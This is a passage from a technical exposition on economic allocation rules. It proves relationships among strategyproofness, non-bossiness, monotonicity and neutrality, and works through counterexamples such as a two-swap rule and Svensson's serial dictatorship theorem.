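The converse also holds when agents may report any ranking. Suppose a group G misreports and the outcome changes from A to B, with Bᵢ ⪰ᵢ Aᵢ for every member i. Root and Ahn construct a third report ≻ᵢ* for each member by moving Bᵢ to the top of her true ranking and keeping the rest in order. For example, if her true ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, with Aᵢ = c and Bᵢ = b, then ≻ᵢ* is b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d.

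Now let each member i of G report ≻ᵢ* while everyone else reports as before, and apply monotonicity twice. When the members of G switch from their true reports to ≻ᵢ*, nothing new moves above Aᵢ, because only Bᵢ moves up and it was already above Aᵢ or equal to it. The rule must therefore still select A. When they switch from their false reports to ≻ᵢ*, nothing new moves above Bᵢ, because ≻ᵢ* ranks Bᵢ first, so the rule must still select B. A rule selects only one allocation at each profile, so A = B and nobody has gained.

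This argument shows that every monotonic rule is group strategyproof if the domain contains the reports ≻ᵢ*. So when the domain contains all rankings, three conditions are equivalent: monotonicity, group strategyproofness, and strategyproofness combined with non-bossiness. Root and Ahn trace this reasoning to Muller and Satterthwaite's work on elections, and credit Pápai with recognising the role of non-bossiness when each agent gets one good.

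The proof requires only that, for any two outcomes a and b an agent might get, the domain contains a preference that ranks a first and b second. Mandal calls this condition "unrestricted top pairs" and attributes it to Alva. An agent can then report her target first and her current good second, so both steps of the proof still work. With ten goods, 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are enough to satisfy the condition, if suitably chosen.

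The same reports help explain why strategyproofness and non-bossiness make a rule easy to audit. Suppose a rule selects A at one profile and B at another, and each agent compares Aᵢ with Bᵢ in the same way at both. If every agent moves these two outcomes to the top without changing their order, monotonicity requires the rule to select both A and B, so A and B are the same allocation. An auditor can therefore refute a false claim that the rule selected B by showing that it selects a different allocation A at some profile where each agent compares Aᵢ with Bᵢ as they do now. Pycia and Ünver define auditability this way and prove that every strategyproof and non-bossy rule has it on the domains they study.

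An agent with monotone preferences over bundles always ranks the set of all goods first, so she cannot rank a smaller target bundle first. Root and Ahn avoid this problem by allowing arbitrary preferences over bundles, including preferences that rank the empty bundle first.

The equivalence still holds on the domain of all strict monotone preferences. If an agent's target Bᵢ differs from her current bundle Aᵢ, she can rank all bundles that contain Bᵢ first, then the remaining bundles that contain Aᵢ, and then everything else, with larger bundles higher within each class. This preference is monotone. The only bundles it ranks above Bᵢ are larger bundles containing Bᵢ, which any monotone report also ranks above Bᵢ. The only bundles it ranks above Aᵢ contain Aᵢ or Bᵢ, and her true preference ranks all of these above Aᵢ too. If the target equals her current bundle, she can rank the bundles that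 contain it first. Monotonicity then gives the same contradiction as before.

The required report may not exist on smaller domains, including the lexicographic and additive ones. So strict preferences alone do not guarantee the equivalence, although authors who work with all rankings often mention only strict preferences when they state it.

Where the equivalence holds, a planner can test for group strategyproofness by checking only single agents and pairs. With ten agents, that means checking 55 groups instead of 1,023. These checks are enough because the proof that group strategyproofness implies strategyproofness and non-bossiness used only groups of one and two. A rule that no single agent or pair can manipulate therefore has both properties, and by the equivalence no larger group can manipulate it either. *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) contains a short proof along these lines. Root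 and Ahn credit the result to Pápai for the case of one good per agent and to Alva for a broad set of preference domains.

### Efficiency within the range

Root and Ahn remark that a group strategyproof rule is efficient within its range, the set of allocations it selects at some profile of reports. This means that no allocation in the range is better than the one selected for some agent and worse for none. Suppose the rule selects A at the true profile ≻, although B is in the range and improves on A in this way. Since B is in the range, the rule selects it at some profile ≻′. All n agents could then get B by reporting ≻′ together, so the rule would not be group strategyproof.

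This argument needs no auxiliary reports, so it works on every domain. The strength of its conclusion depends on the size of the rule's range. A constant rule has only one allocation in its range, so it is trivially efficient within that range, even if the allocation suits the agents badly. But a group strategyproof rule whose range contains every feasible allocation is Pareto efficient. Root and Ahn use this to prove that sequential dictatorships are efficient when all rankings are possible. If every agent ranks her part of a feasible allocation first, a sequential dictatorship selects that allocation, so its range contains every feasible allocation.

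Serial-quota rules are group strategyproof on any domain of strict preferences. Suppose a group's misreport changes the outcome, and consider the first agent in the choosing order whose bundle changes. The agents ahead of her take the same bundles, so she has the same bundles to choose from. Her bundle can therefore change only if she misreported, which makes her a member of the group. She is worse off, because a truthful report would have given her the best available bundle and her preferences are strict.

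A serial-quota rule is thus efficient within its range, but the range contains only allocations that match the quotas. In the earlier example, agent 1 has a quota of one and takes a, though both agents would rather swap a for {b, c}. The swap would give agent 1 two goods, so it is outside the range, and group strategyproofness does not rule out this inefficiency.

When each agent gets one good and can report any ranking, strategyproofness and non-bossiness imply efficiency within the rule's range. Neutrality then has to make the range large enough for full Pareto efficiency. When agents have lexicographic preferences over bundles, strategyproofness and non-bossiness do not guarantee efficiency even within the range.

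### Two swaps

Suppose agent 1 starts with a and b, agent 2 starts with c and d, and both have lexicographic preferences. A rule swaps a and c if each agent ranks the good they would receive above the one they would give up, and it swaps b and d under the same condition. Each swap depends only on how the agents rank the two goods involved.

This two-swap rule is strategyproof. Agent 1 always gets one good from {a, c} and one from {b, d}. Agent 2's report determines whether agent 1 has a choice within each pair, and where she has one, she gets the good she reports as better. Under lexicographic preferences, replacing a good with a better one always improves the bundle, so reporting truthfully gives her the best bundle available. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. The rule is also non-bossy, because it gives out every good and there are only two agents.

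Now let the true rankings be

- agent 1: c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a
- agent 2: b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d.

Agent 1 does not want to exchange b for d, and agent 2 does not want to exchange c for a, so neither exchange takes place. Agent 1 keeps {a, b} and agent 2 keeps {c, d}. But each agent would prefer making both exchanges to making neither. Agent 1 would get {c, d}, which contains her favourite good, c, and agent 2 would get {a, b}, which contains her favourite, b. The rule selects this allocation when the agents report that they want both exchanges, so it is in the rule's range.

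The agents can bring it about if each misreports their preferences slightly. Agent 1 reports c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a, and agent 2 reports b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d. The table shows the outcome for each combination of true and false reports.

| | Agent 2 tells the truth | Agent 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 tells the truth | Agent 1: {a, b}; agent 2: {c, d} | Agent 1: {b, c}; agent 2: {a, d} |
| Agent 1 lies | Agent 1: {a, d}; agent 2: {b, c} | Agent 1: {c, d}; agent 2: {a, b} |

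Agent 1 ranks the four possible bundles, from best to worst, as {b, c}, {c, d}, {a, b}, {a, d}. Agent 2 ranks them as {b, c}, {a, b}, {c, d}, {a, d}. The agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by telling the truth whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome when both lie to the outcome when neither does. Agent 1 would have to rely on agent 2's promise to lie, since agent 2 gains by telling the truth once agent 1 has lied. In Pycia and Ünver's example, agent 1 could help agent 3 without making herself worse off. Non-bossiness excludes such favours, but here each agent loses something by granting a favour and gains more from the other's.

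The proof of group strategyproofness fails because agent 1 lacks the report it would need. That report would have to keep {b, c} below her target {c, d}, as her false report does, so she would have to rank d above b. It would also have to keep {a, d} below her current bundle {a, b}, as her true preference does, so she would have to rank b above d. No lexicographic preference does both, and neither does any additive or responsive preference. A monotone preference can, if it treats some goods as complements. One such preference begins

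abcd, acd, bcd, cd, abc, abd, ab.

Adding such preferences to the domain would also break the two-swap rule. An agent who values c and d together but has little use for either alone cannot express this by comparing goods within each pair.

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* that when two agents have additive values, every strategyproof partition rule is a picking-exchange rule. Such a rule can have a picking part, an exchange part or both. In the picking part, each agent chooses from a fixed list of offers and the other gets what is left. In one of their examples, with the goods relabelled, agent 1 chooses {a, b}, {b, c} or {d} from the first four goods, and agent 2 chooses e or f from the other two. In the exchange part, the agents can trade certain sets of goods if both want to. The two-swap rule has only an exchange part,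 while the rule that lets one heir choose between the house and all the furniture has only a picking part.

Picking can create the same problem as exchange. Suppose agent 1 chooses between a and c, agent 2 chooses between b and d, and each also gets the good the other leaves. Agent 1 ranks b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d and agent 2 ranks a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c. If both choose truthfully, agent 1 gets {a, d} and agent 2 gets {b, c}. Each would rather have the other's bundle, since it contains her favourite good. They would swap bundles if agent 1 took c and agent 2 took d.

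Offering fewer trades can prevent such joint lies. If the agents can exchange only {a, b} for {c, d}, and do so when both prefer it, the rule has just two possible outcomes and is group strategyproof. At the profile above, they make the exchange and both gain. But they can no longer exchange only a for c, even when that would help both. The rule is efficient within its range partly because the range is so small.

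*Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* (2023) studies a related problem in which every agent owns one good of each type, such as a house and a car. It notes that group strategyproofness is stronger than strategyproofness and non-bossiness combined when preferences are separable, meaning that an agent's ranking of houses does not depend on which car she has. It also proves that only one strategyproof and non-bossy rule ensures that nobody loses by taking part and that no two agents would rather have each other's bundles. Under that rule, agents trade whole bundles.

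The two-swap rule is not neutral. If both agents report a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, no exchange benefits both, so agent 1 keeps {a, b}. If a and c switch places in both reports, the reports still agree and agent 1 still keeps {a, b}, but a neutral rule would give her {b, c}. Because the rule is not neutral, the example leaves open whether all three properties together imply efficiency for lexicographic preferences. But a proof that they do must use neutrality for more than enlarging the range, since the improvement the agents miss in the example is already in the range.

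### Identical goods

Neither direction of the equivalence holds when some houses are identical and every agent is indifferent between houses of the same type but strictly ranks the types. Klaus proves this in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* with three-agent counterexamples, in which agents 1 and 2 each own a house of type a and agent 3 owns one of type b.

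In Klaus's first counterexample, everyone keeps her own house, except that agents 1 and 2 swap houses whenever agent 3 prefers type a. The swap doesn't change the type of house anyone gets, so no group can gain by lying. But the rule is bossy, because agent 3's report changes which houses agents 1 and 2 get but not which house she gets.

The other counterexample is strategyproof and non-bossy, but a group can manipulate it. Everyone keeps her house unless agent 1 prefers type b and agent 3 prefers type a. If they do and agent 2 prefers type a, agents 1 and 3 exchange houses. If they do and agent 2 prefers type b, agent 1 gets agent 2's house, agent 2 gets agent 3's and agent 3 gets agent 1's. Suppose agents 1 and 3 really prefer type a and agent 2 prefers type b. If everyone tells the truth, nobody moves. If agent 1 claims to prefer type b, she gets agent 2's house, which is just as good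 as her own, and agents 2 and 3 both get the type they want. Non-bossiness does not rule this out, because agent 1's own house changes too.

Klaus restores the equivalence by stating non-bossiness in terms of welfare. A rule is welfare non-bossy if an agent whose changed report leaves her own welfare the same cannot make anyone else better or worse off. With identical houses, a rule is group strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and welfare non-bossy. The proof again gives each member of a manipulating group a report that ranks the type of her target house first and the type of her current house second. Such reports exist because agents may rank the types in any order.

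Pycia and Ünver's three-way equivalence covers a similar situation, in which each agent has fixed classes of allocations among which she is always indifferent and may report any strict ranking of those classes. Pycia and Ünver treat two allocations as one if all agents are always indifferent between them. Under that convention, the first of Klaus's rules always selects the same allocation, so it is no longer bossy. Klaus's other rule becomes bossy, because agent 1 can change what the others get while keeping a house of the same type.

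It matters that these indifferences are fixed. Suppose two agents each get one of two goods, a and b, and may report indifference between them. If agent 1 reports a preference, she gets the good she prefers. If only agent 1 reports indifference, agent 2 gets the good she prefers and agent 1 gets the other. If both report indifference, agent 1 gets a. No group can manipulate this rule, because agent 2 misses out on her favourite only when agent 1 strictly prefers the same good, and agent 1 would then lose by giving it up. Yet the rule is not welfare non-bossy. If agent 1 is indifferent and agent 2 prefers b, agent 1 can claim to prefer b and get it, which makes agent 2 worse off without changing agent 1's own welfare.

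## One good per agent: the proof by renaming along a cycle

Svensson proved that when nobody owns the goods at the start and each agent receives exactly one, a rule is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. It is easy to show that serial dictatorships have the three properties, because they are serial-quota rules in which every quota is one, and all serial-quota rules have them. It is harder to show that no other rule has all three.

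### What the theorem assumes

There are n agents and m goods, with m at least n. *Breaking Ties among Equals* points out that Svensson's model allows spare goods but requires every agent to receive a real one. Svensson does not assume that the rule is efficient, or even that it is non-wasteful (in this model, that no agent ever prefers a spare good to her own); both follow from the three properties.

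Agents may report any strict ranking of the goods. This is no extra restriction if the domain is closed under renaming, because renaming the goods can turn any ranking into any other, so a domain that contains one ranking contains all m! of them. There is therefore only one such domain to consider when each agent receives one good, whereas there are many when agents receive bundles.

Svensson's article also has a theorem that characterizes the core mechanism for goods that already have owners. This mechanism selects the allocation that no group of owners could improve on by trading among themselves. The theorem assumes strategyproofness, a guarantee that nobody loses by taking part, and an efficiency condition that Svensson calls Pareto consistency. In the theorem without owners, efficiency follows from the other premises, but here the efficiency condition is needed because a rule that leaves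 every owner with her own good meets the other two.

With three agents and three goods, there are 216 profiles and six allocations. Renaming the goods turns any profile into one of the 36 where agent 1 reports a ≻ b ≻ c, so the outcomes at those 36 profiles determine a neutral rule. Each outcome can be any of the six allocations, which gives 6³⁶ neutral rules, or about 10²⁸. By Svensson's theorem, only six of them are also strategyproof and non-bossy, one for each order of the agents.

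With two agents and two goods, there are only four neutral rules. Two of them give both agents their favourites whenever the favourites differ, and these are the two serial dictatorships. The other two give each agent the good she likes less whenever the favourites differ. Under either of these, when both agents report the same ranking, one particular agent gets the good that both rank last. When the true favourites differ, that agent can copy the other's report and get the good she prefers, so neither rule is strategyproof.

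### Three agents who would all trade

The proof of efficiency is easiest to follow in an example. Here bac means the ranking b ≻ a ≻ c, and (a, b, c) means the allocation that gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3. Suppose that the agents report bac, cba and acb, and that a rule with the three properties selects (a, b, c). Each agent gets her second choice, but all three would get their favourites if agent 2 gave b to agent 1, agent 1 gave a to agent 3, and agent 3 gave c to agent 2.

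Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives each agent's good the name of the good she wants. Agent 1's report changes from bac to cba, agent 2's from cba to acb, and agent 3's from acb to bac. By neutrality, the rule must select (b, c, a) for these new reports. The agents then go back to their original reports one at a time.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | bac | cba | acb | (a, b, c) |
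| After renaming | cba | acb | bac | (b, c, a) |
| Agent 1 goes back | bac | acb | bac | (b, c, a) |
| Agent 2 goes back | bac | cba | bac | (b, c, a) |
| Agent 3 goes back | bac | cba | acb | (b, c, a) |

Each agent who goes back moves the good she now holds to the top of her ranking. Every strategyproof and non-bossy rule is monotonic, so the outcome stays the same at each of these steps. The last row has the same reports as the first but a different outcome. A rule selects only one allocation at each profile, so no rule with the three properties can select (a, b, c) here.

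If a neutral rule selects (a, b, c) at the original profile, its outcome must change in one of the last three rows of the table, and that change shows which other condition the rule violates. If the agent who returns to her original ranking in that row loses her good, the rule is not strategyproof, because that good is first in her original ranking and she could have kept it by reporting the renamed ranking. If she keeps her good and the others' goods change, the rule is bossy.

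### The general argument

Let f be a rule with the three properties, and assume for now that there are no spare goods. Suppose f selects an inefficient allocation A. In any Pareto improvement on A, every agent whose good changes must gain, because preferences are strict. Her new good belonged to someone else, who must also get a new good. Following the goods from one agent to the next eventually leads back to an agent already visited, so the improvement contains a trading cycle. Let B be the allocation that results when the members of one such cycle trade and everyone else keeps her good.

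The proof has three steps.

1. Each member i of the cycle reports Bᵢ first and Aᵢ second, with the other goods below in any order. Everyone outside the cycle moves her own good to the top. Call the new profile ≻*. The only good that a member ranks above Aᵢ is Bᵢ, which was already above it. By monotonicity, f(≻*) = A.
2. Let π be the renaming with π(Aᵢ) = Bᵢ for every agent. It moves names around the cycle and leaves all other names alone. If every report in ≻* changes accordingly, f must select B by neutrality.
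3. The agents go back to ≻*. Every agent ranks Bᵢ first there, since Bᵢ = Aᵢ for those outside the cycle. By monotonicity, f(≻*) = B.

Since A and B are different allocations, this is a contradiction, and f must be efficient.

In the three-agent example, the original reports already had the form of ≻*, so the first step changed nothing. In general that step is necessary, mostly because of agents outside the cycle. Suppose agents 1 and 2 want to swap a and b, while agent 3 has c and reports acb. Exchanging the names a and b turns her report into bca. Changing it back to acb would lift a above c, the good she has, so monotonicity does not apply. If she first moves c to the top, her report is cab before the renaming and cba after it. Since c is on top in both, monotonicity covers the change back.

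The proof fails at a different step for each of the three inefficient rules in the earlier comparison of the properties. All three were applied to the reports abc, cba and bca.

- Under the rule that gives each agent in turn the good she ranks lowest, agent 1 gets c and agent 2 gets a, and they would like to swap. The first step has agent 1 report acb, but she then gets b instead of c. The rule is not monotonic.
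- Under the constant rule, the second step fails, because renaming the goods in the reports has no effect on the outcome.
- Under the bossy rule, agent 1 gets a, and her ranking gives b to agent 2 and c to agent 3, who would like to swap. Exchanging the names b and c turns agent 1's report into acb, which brings the swap about. When she goes back to abc in the third step, she keeps a but undoes the swap.

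The bossy rule fails to be efficient because it lets the one agent with no stake in the trade decide whether the other two get what they want, which non-bossiness forbids.

*Breaking Ties among Equals* cites a theorem by Demeulemeester and Klaus (2025) that a monotonic rule is efficient if it is non-wasteful and never leaves two agents who would both gain by swapping. So if a monotonic rule leaves three or more agents who would all gain by trading along a cycle at one profile, it must waste a good or leave such a pair at some profile.

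The three-agent example shows how this can happen. Suppose agent 2 reports cab instead of cba. She cannot get c, because she would then have gained by lying at the original profile. If she still gets b, the others also keep their goods, and she and agent 1 would both gain by swapping. If she gets a, agents 2 and 3 would both gain by swapping if agent 1 has b, and agents 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping if agent 1 has c.

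A proof along these lines would need to swap only two names at a time. This does not weaken the neutrality assumption, because every renaming is a series of such swaps.

### Improvements that use a spare good

With spare goods, an improvement may be a chain instead of a cycle. Suppose agent 1 has a and prefers the spare good d, while agent 2 has b and prefers a. If both get the good they prefer, b is left over. The proof still works if the renaming closes the chain into a cycle by renaming a to d, b to a, and d to b. Agent 1's good is then named d and agent 2's is named a, as the second step requires. The spare good can take whichever name is left, because its name doesn't affect anyone's outcome.

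A neutral rule therefore cannot hold back a particular good. Suppose a college has four rooms for three students and always keeps room d empty, while the students choose among the other three in a fixed order. If everyone likes d best, every student would rather have d than her own room. *Breaking Ties among Equals* uses a rule of this kind to show that a strategyproof and non-bossy rule can be wasteful. The rule is not neutral, because if a and d traded places in every report, a neutral rule would have to give d to the student who had a.

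### Neutrality and the range

Efficiency also follows from the size of the rule's range. Suppose a neutral rule selects A at some profile, and let B be any other allocation that gives each agent one good. No two agents share a good in A or in B, so there is a renaming π with π(Aᵢ) = Bᵢ for every agent i. Both allocations leave the same number of goods unassigned, and π can match these in any way. If π is applied to every agent's report, the rule selects B. The range of a neutral rule therefore contains every allocation that gives each agent one good, which means all 24 such allocations when there are three agents and four goods.

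This step does not depend on incentives, since even the rule that gives each agent the good she ranks lowest has full range. When agents can report any ranking, a strategyproof and non-bossy rule is also group strategyproof and therefore, as *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* observes, efficient within its range. If the rule has full range, it is then Pareto efficient. Spare goods need no special treatment, and *Breaking Ties among Equals* gives this implication as the reason Svensson does not have to assume non-wastefulness.

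The cycle proof and the range proof are more similar than they look. In the example, the agents' true rankings are bac, cba and acb, and the rule gives everyone her second choice. If they jointly submit the false reports in the second row of the table, cba, acb and bac, they all get their favourites. The range proof rules out the second-choice outcome because the group could manipulate the rule, while the cycle proof derives a contradiction directly from monotonicity. The first step of the cycle proof ranks the target good first and the current good second, using the same reports as the proof that monotonicity implies group strategyproofness.

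The weaker form of group strategyproofness, which forbids only lies from which every member gains, is not enough for the range proof. The bossy rule satisfies it and is neutral, so its range is full, but it is inefficient. Agents 2 and 3 can get their swap only if agent 1 changes her report, and she gains nothing from doing so.

### Reading off the choosing order

Neither proof so far shows that the rule is a serial dictatorship. Chernulich and Yenmez describe the classical argument that it is, which they trace to Svensson. The argument derives the choosing order from a profile where all agents report the same ranking, then extends it to all other profiles by monotonicity. When there are as many goods as agents, it does not require proving efficiency first.

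Suppose everyone reports the same ranking. Each good goes to a different agent, so call the agent who gets the good in place k iₖ. Any other common ranking can be obtained from this one by renaming the goods, so by neutrality iₖ gets the good in place k whichever ranking the agents share.

Let ≻ be any profile. Let the agents choose in the order i₁, …, iₙ, each taking her favourite of what is left, and let yₖ be the good that iₖ takes. If everyone reported the common ranking y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₙ, the rule would give yₖ to iₖ. Any good that iₖ ranks above yₖ in ≻ was already taken when her turn came, or she would have chosen it, so it is one of y₁, …, yₖ₋₁. These goods are also above yₖ in the common ranking. By monotonicity, the allocation therefore stays the same when the agents switch from the common ranking to their reports in ≻, so the rule selects the same allocation at ≻ as the serial dictatorship.

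For example, suppose that when four agents all report abcd, a rule gives a to agent 3, b to agent 1, c to agent 4 and d to agent 2. The order is then 3, 1, 4, 2. Let the actual reports be

- agent 1: b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a
- agent 2: d ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a
- agent 3: b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d
- agent 4: b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c.

Choosing in this order, agent 3 takes b, agent 1 takes d, agent 4 takes a and agent 2 gets c. The common starting ranking is bdac.

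| Agent | Good | Ranked above it in bdac | Ranked above it in her own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | none | none |
| 1 | d | b | b |
| 4 | a | b, d | b |
| 2 | c | b, d, a | d, b |

No agent's own report puts anything new above her good, so the rule must give the agents these goods. The allocation when everyone reports abcd therefore determines the outcome at all 331,776 profiles.

With spare goods, the argument needs one more step. Neutrality still implies that when all agents report the same ranking, each agent's good has a fixed place in it, whatever the ranking is. But these places might not be the top n. Suppose two agents both report abc, and the rule gives a to agent 1 and c to agent 2, leaving b spare. By neutrality, if both report acb, agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets b.

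Now let agent 1 report abc and agent 2 report bca. Compared with the profile where both report abc, agent 2 ranks nothing new above c, so she should still get c. Compared with the profile where both report acb, agent 2 has moved b to the top and agent 1 still ranks a first, so agent 2 should still get b. This is a contradiction, so the rule cannot leave b spare. The same reasoning applies whenever a spare good stands above an assigned one in a common ranking. The agents therefore get the top n goods, and the rest of the proof works as before if the common ranking lists the chosen goods first and the spare goods after them.

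### Agents who can go without a good

The theorem fails if agents can end up with nothing, either because there are too few goods or because they would rather have none of them. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources*, use the familiar rule that gives nobody anything as a counterexample. Renaming applies only to goods, so it cannot turn "nothing" into a good. A neutral rule's range therefore need not contain every feasible allocation, and this rule's range contains only the allocation in which everyone gets nothing.

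Pycia and Ünver therefore also require the rule to be non-wasteful and never to give an agent a good that she ranks below getting nothing. Efficiency then no longer depends on neutrality. Take any allocation B and let each agent rank her part of B first. An agent who gets a good in B ranks "nothing" second. Nobody else will accept her good, and the rule may not waste it, so she must get it. An agent who gets nothing in B accepts no good, so she gets nothing. The range therefore contains every allocation, and group strategyproofness then implies efficiency.

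Neutrality still restricts the choosing order, but less than before. Pycia and Ünver prove that the rules which satisfy all the premises are "binary serial dictatorships". In these rules, who chooses next may depend on which earlier agents took a good and which took nothing, but not on which goods they took. For example, agent 1 may choose first, followed by agent 2 if agent 1 takes a good and by agent 3 if agent 1 takes nothing.

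Svensson's proof does not extend to this case. With three goods, there are 24 ways to rank the goods and "nothing". Renaming the goods never changes the position of "nothing", so the rankings fall into four classes of six, one for each position. Neutrality links two rankings shared by all agents only if they are in the same class, so one profile no longer reveals the whole order of agents. If everyone prefers every good to nothing, only one class remains, and non-wasteful rules with the three properties are again serial dictatorships.

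The conclusion that the rule is a serial dictatorship also depends on neutrality among all goods. Pycia and Ünver consider houses and cars, with a rule that has to be neutral only among the houses. One agent may then control the houses and another the cars. Each takes her favourite item if she controls it, and they trade if each controls the other's favourite. Such rules are group strategyproof and efficient, but they are not serial dictatorships.

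### What each proof uses

The three proofs of the one-good theorem use different parts of the premises.

| Proof | Incentive premise | Where it applies neutrality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading cycle | Monotonicity | A profile where each agent ranks her part of the improvement first | Efficiency |
| Range | Group strategyproofness | Any one profile | Efficiency |
| Choosing order | Monotonicity | Profiles where all rankings agree | Serial dictatorship |

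Of the proofs, the choosing-order proof assumes the least neutrality and establishes the most. It renames goods only in profiles where all agents have the same ranking, but it determines the whole rule, and efficiency follows. The conclusion therefore holds even if neutrality is assumed only for those profiles.

The range proof is the shortest, but only because most of its argument is contained in the earlier result that group strategyproofness is equivalent to strategyproofness and non-bossiness together. In the cycle proof, agents need to rank the target good first and their current good second only at the one profile the proof constructs. This makes it the easiest of the three to adapt to lexicographic preferences over bundles. For those preferences, Babaioff and Manaker Morag also prove efficiency first and derive the choosing order from it.

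## Several goods with lexicographic preferences: the trading-cycle proof

The two-swap rule is strategyproof and non-bossy but not neutral, and it can leave two agents with bundles they would both prefer to exchange. Babaioff and Manaker Morag prove that when agents have lexicographic preferences, every partition rule that is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral is Pareto efficient.

Earlier theorems about agents who receive several goods assumed some form of efficiency, including Pápai's and John Hatfield's 2009 theorem for agents who all receive the same number of goods. Hosseini and Larson allow any quotas but assume lexicographic preferences. They state that a rule is strategyproof, non-bossy, neutral and efficient among allocations of the same number of goods if and only if it is a serial-quota rule. Hosseini and colleagues later relied on a version of this theorem that assumes ordinary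 Pareto efficiency. Babaioff and Manaker Morag derive efficiency instead of assuming it.

The proof combines two results. First, a rule with the three properties never leaves agents a mutually beneficial cycle of trades in which each gives up one good and receives one. Second, under lexicographic preferences, every Pareto improvement on an allocation of all the goods contains such a cycle.

### Trades of one good each

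A single-good trading cycle is a list of two or more goods, each held by a different agent. Each agent gives her good to the holder of the next good on the list, and the last agent gives hers to the first. Let xᵢ be the good that agent i gives up, yᵢ the good she receives, and Rᵢ the goods she keeps. The trade changes her bundle from Rᵢ ∪ {xᵢ} to Rᵢ ∪ {yᵢ}. The cycle is strictly improving if every agent in it prefers her new bundle, which under lexicographic preferences means that she ranks yᵢ above xᵢ.

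The profile at which the two-swap rule fails will serve as the example. The rankings are

- agent 1: c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a
- agent 2: b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d,

and the rule gives {a, b} to agent 1 and {c, d} to agent 2. The rule makes no provision for exchanging b and c, but both agents would gain from it. This exchange is a strictly improving single-good trading cycle, and it would leave agent 1 with {a, c} and agent 2 with {b, d}.

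### Why no such cycle can remain

Suppose a rule f has the three properties but, at some profile ≻, selects an allocation A that leaves a strictly improving single-good trading cycle. Let B be the allocation after the trade. As in the case where each agent gets one good, the plan is to find a profile ≻* at which f would have to select both A and B.

Every report in ≻* is lexicographic, so a ranking of single goods describes it completely. A member of the cycle ranks the goods in the order

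Rᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ, all other goods.

Each agent in the cycle ranks the goods she keeps, Rᵢ, first, then the good she would gain, then the good she would give, then the rest. An agent outside the cycle ranks all the goods she holds first. The order within Rᵢ, within an outsider's bundle and among the remaining goods is arbitrary. If each agent holds only one good, Rᵢ is empty, and these are the reports from the one-good proof.

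The kept goods come first, even if the agent likes them least, because otherwise other bundles could move above the one she holds. Suppose an agent ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, holds {a, c} and would receive b in exchange for c. If she reported b ≻ c ≻ a, with the target first and the kept good last, {b} would rank above {a, c}. But {b} ranks below {a, c} in her true preference, so monotonicity would not apply to the change.

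With the kept goods on top, f must select A at ≻*. Suppose a cycle member's new report ranks a bundle above Aᵢ. The bundle must contain all of Rᵢ, because those goods come first, and either yᵢ or xᵢ together with some further good. If it contains yᵢ, it includes all of Rᵢ ∪ {yᵢ}, which she already preferred to Aᵢ because the cycle is strictly improving. Otherwise, it strictly contains Aᵢ. In both cases, her true preference also ranks the bundle above Aᵢ. For an agent outside the cycle, the new report ranks only bundles that strictly contain Aᵢ above it. No agent's new report therefore ranks a bundle above Aᵢ that her true preference did not, so monotonicity gives f(≻*) = A.

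Let π be the renaming that sends xᵢ to yᵢ for every member of the cycle and fixes every other good. Each member holds exactly one good from the cycle, so π leaves Rᵢ unchanged and turns her bundle into Rᵢ ∪ {yᵢ}. It does not affect the bundles of agents outside the cycle. By neutrality, f selects B when every agent applies π to the goods in her ≻* report.

Finally, the agents switch back from the renamed reports to ≻*. In ≻*, the goods in Bᵢ fill the top places of agent i's ranking, so only bundles that strictly contain Bᵢ rank above it. Every monotone preference, including the renamed report, also ranks those bundles above Bᵢ. The monotonicity of f therefore gives f(≻*) = B. Since A and B are different allocations, this is a contradiction, so f cannot leave such a cycle.

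This half of the proof uses strategyproofness and non-bossiness in the two steps that apply monotonicity, and neutrality only between those steps. Agents must be able to report lexicographic preferences, but their true preferences need only be strict and monotone, and f need not give out every good. The other half of the proof requires that true preferences be lexicographic and that f give out every good.

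### The example, step by step

In the example, agent 1 keeps a, would gain c and give up b, so her constructed report is a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d. Agent 2 keeps d, would gain b and give up c, so hers is d ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. The renaming exchanges the names b and c. The table compares the two-swap rule with a hypothetical rule that has all three properties but starts from the same allocation. It omits the ≻ signs from rankings and lists agent 1's bundle first.

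| Reports | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Rule with all three properties | Two-swap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | cbda | bcad | {a, b}, {c, d} | {a, b}, {c, d} |
| Constructed | acbd | dbca | {a, b}, {c, d} | {a, b}, {c, d} |
| Constructed, with b and c renamed | abcd | dcba | {a, c}, {b, d} | {a, b}, {c, d} |
| Constructed again | acbd | dbca | {a, c}, {b, d} | {a, b}, {c, d} |

We can check the move from the true reports to the constructed ones by listing bundles. Agent 1 truly prefers ten bundles to {a, b}: the eight that contain c, along with {b, d} and {a, b, d}. Her constructed report ranks only five bundles above {a, b}, all of them among those ten: {a, c}, the three larger bundles that contain it, and {a, b, d}.

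The supposed rule selects different allocations in the second and fourth rows, although the reports are the same. The two-swap rule avoids this contradiction because it violates neutrality in the third row. Neutrality requires that exchanging b and c in both reports give agent 1 {a, c}. But the rule still pairs a with c and b with d, and agent 1 now ranks a above c and b above d, so she keeps {a, b}.

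The two-swap rule never selects ({a, c}, {b, d}), because agent 1 always gets exactly one of a and c. If the rule were neutral, its range would include this allocation, but the proof also requires f to select B at a particular profile, one from which monotonicity implies that f selects B at ≻* too.

### Every improvement contains a single-good cycle

Now suppose that f gives out every good and selects A, and that some allocation B is a Pareto improvement on A. B may reassign any number of goods, and agents may end up with more or fewer goods than under A. Since preferences are strict, every agent i whose bundle differs between A and B prefers Bᵢ to Aᵢ.

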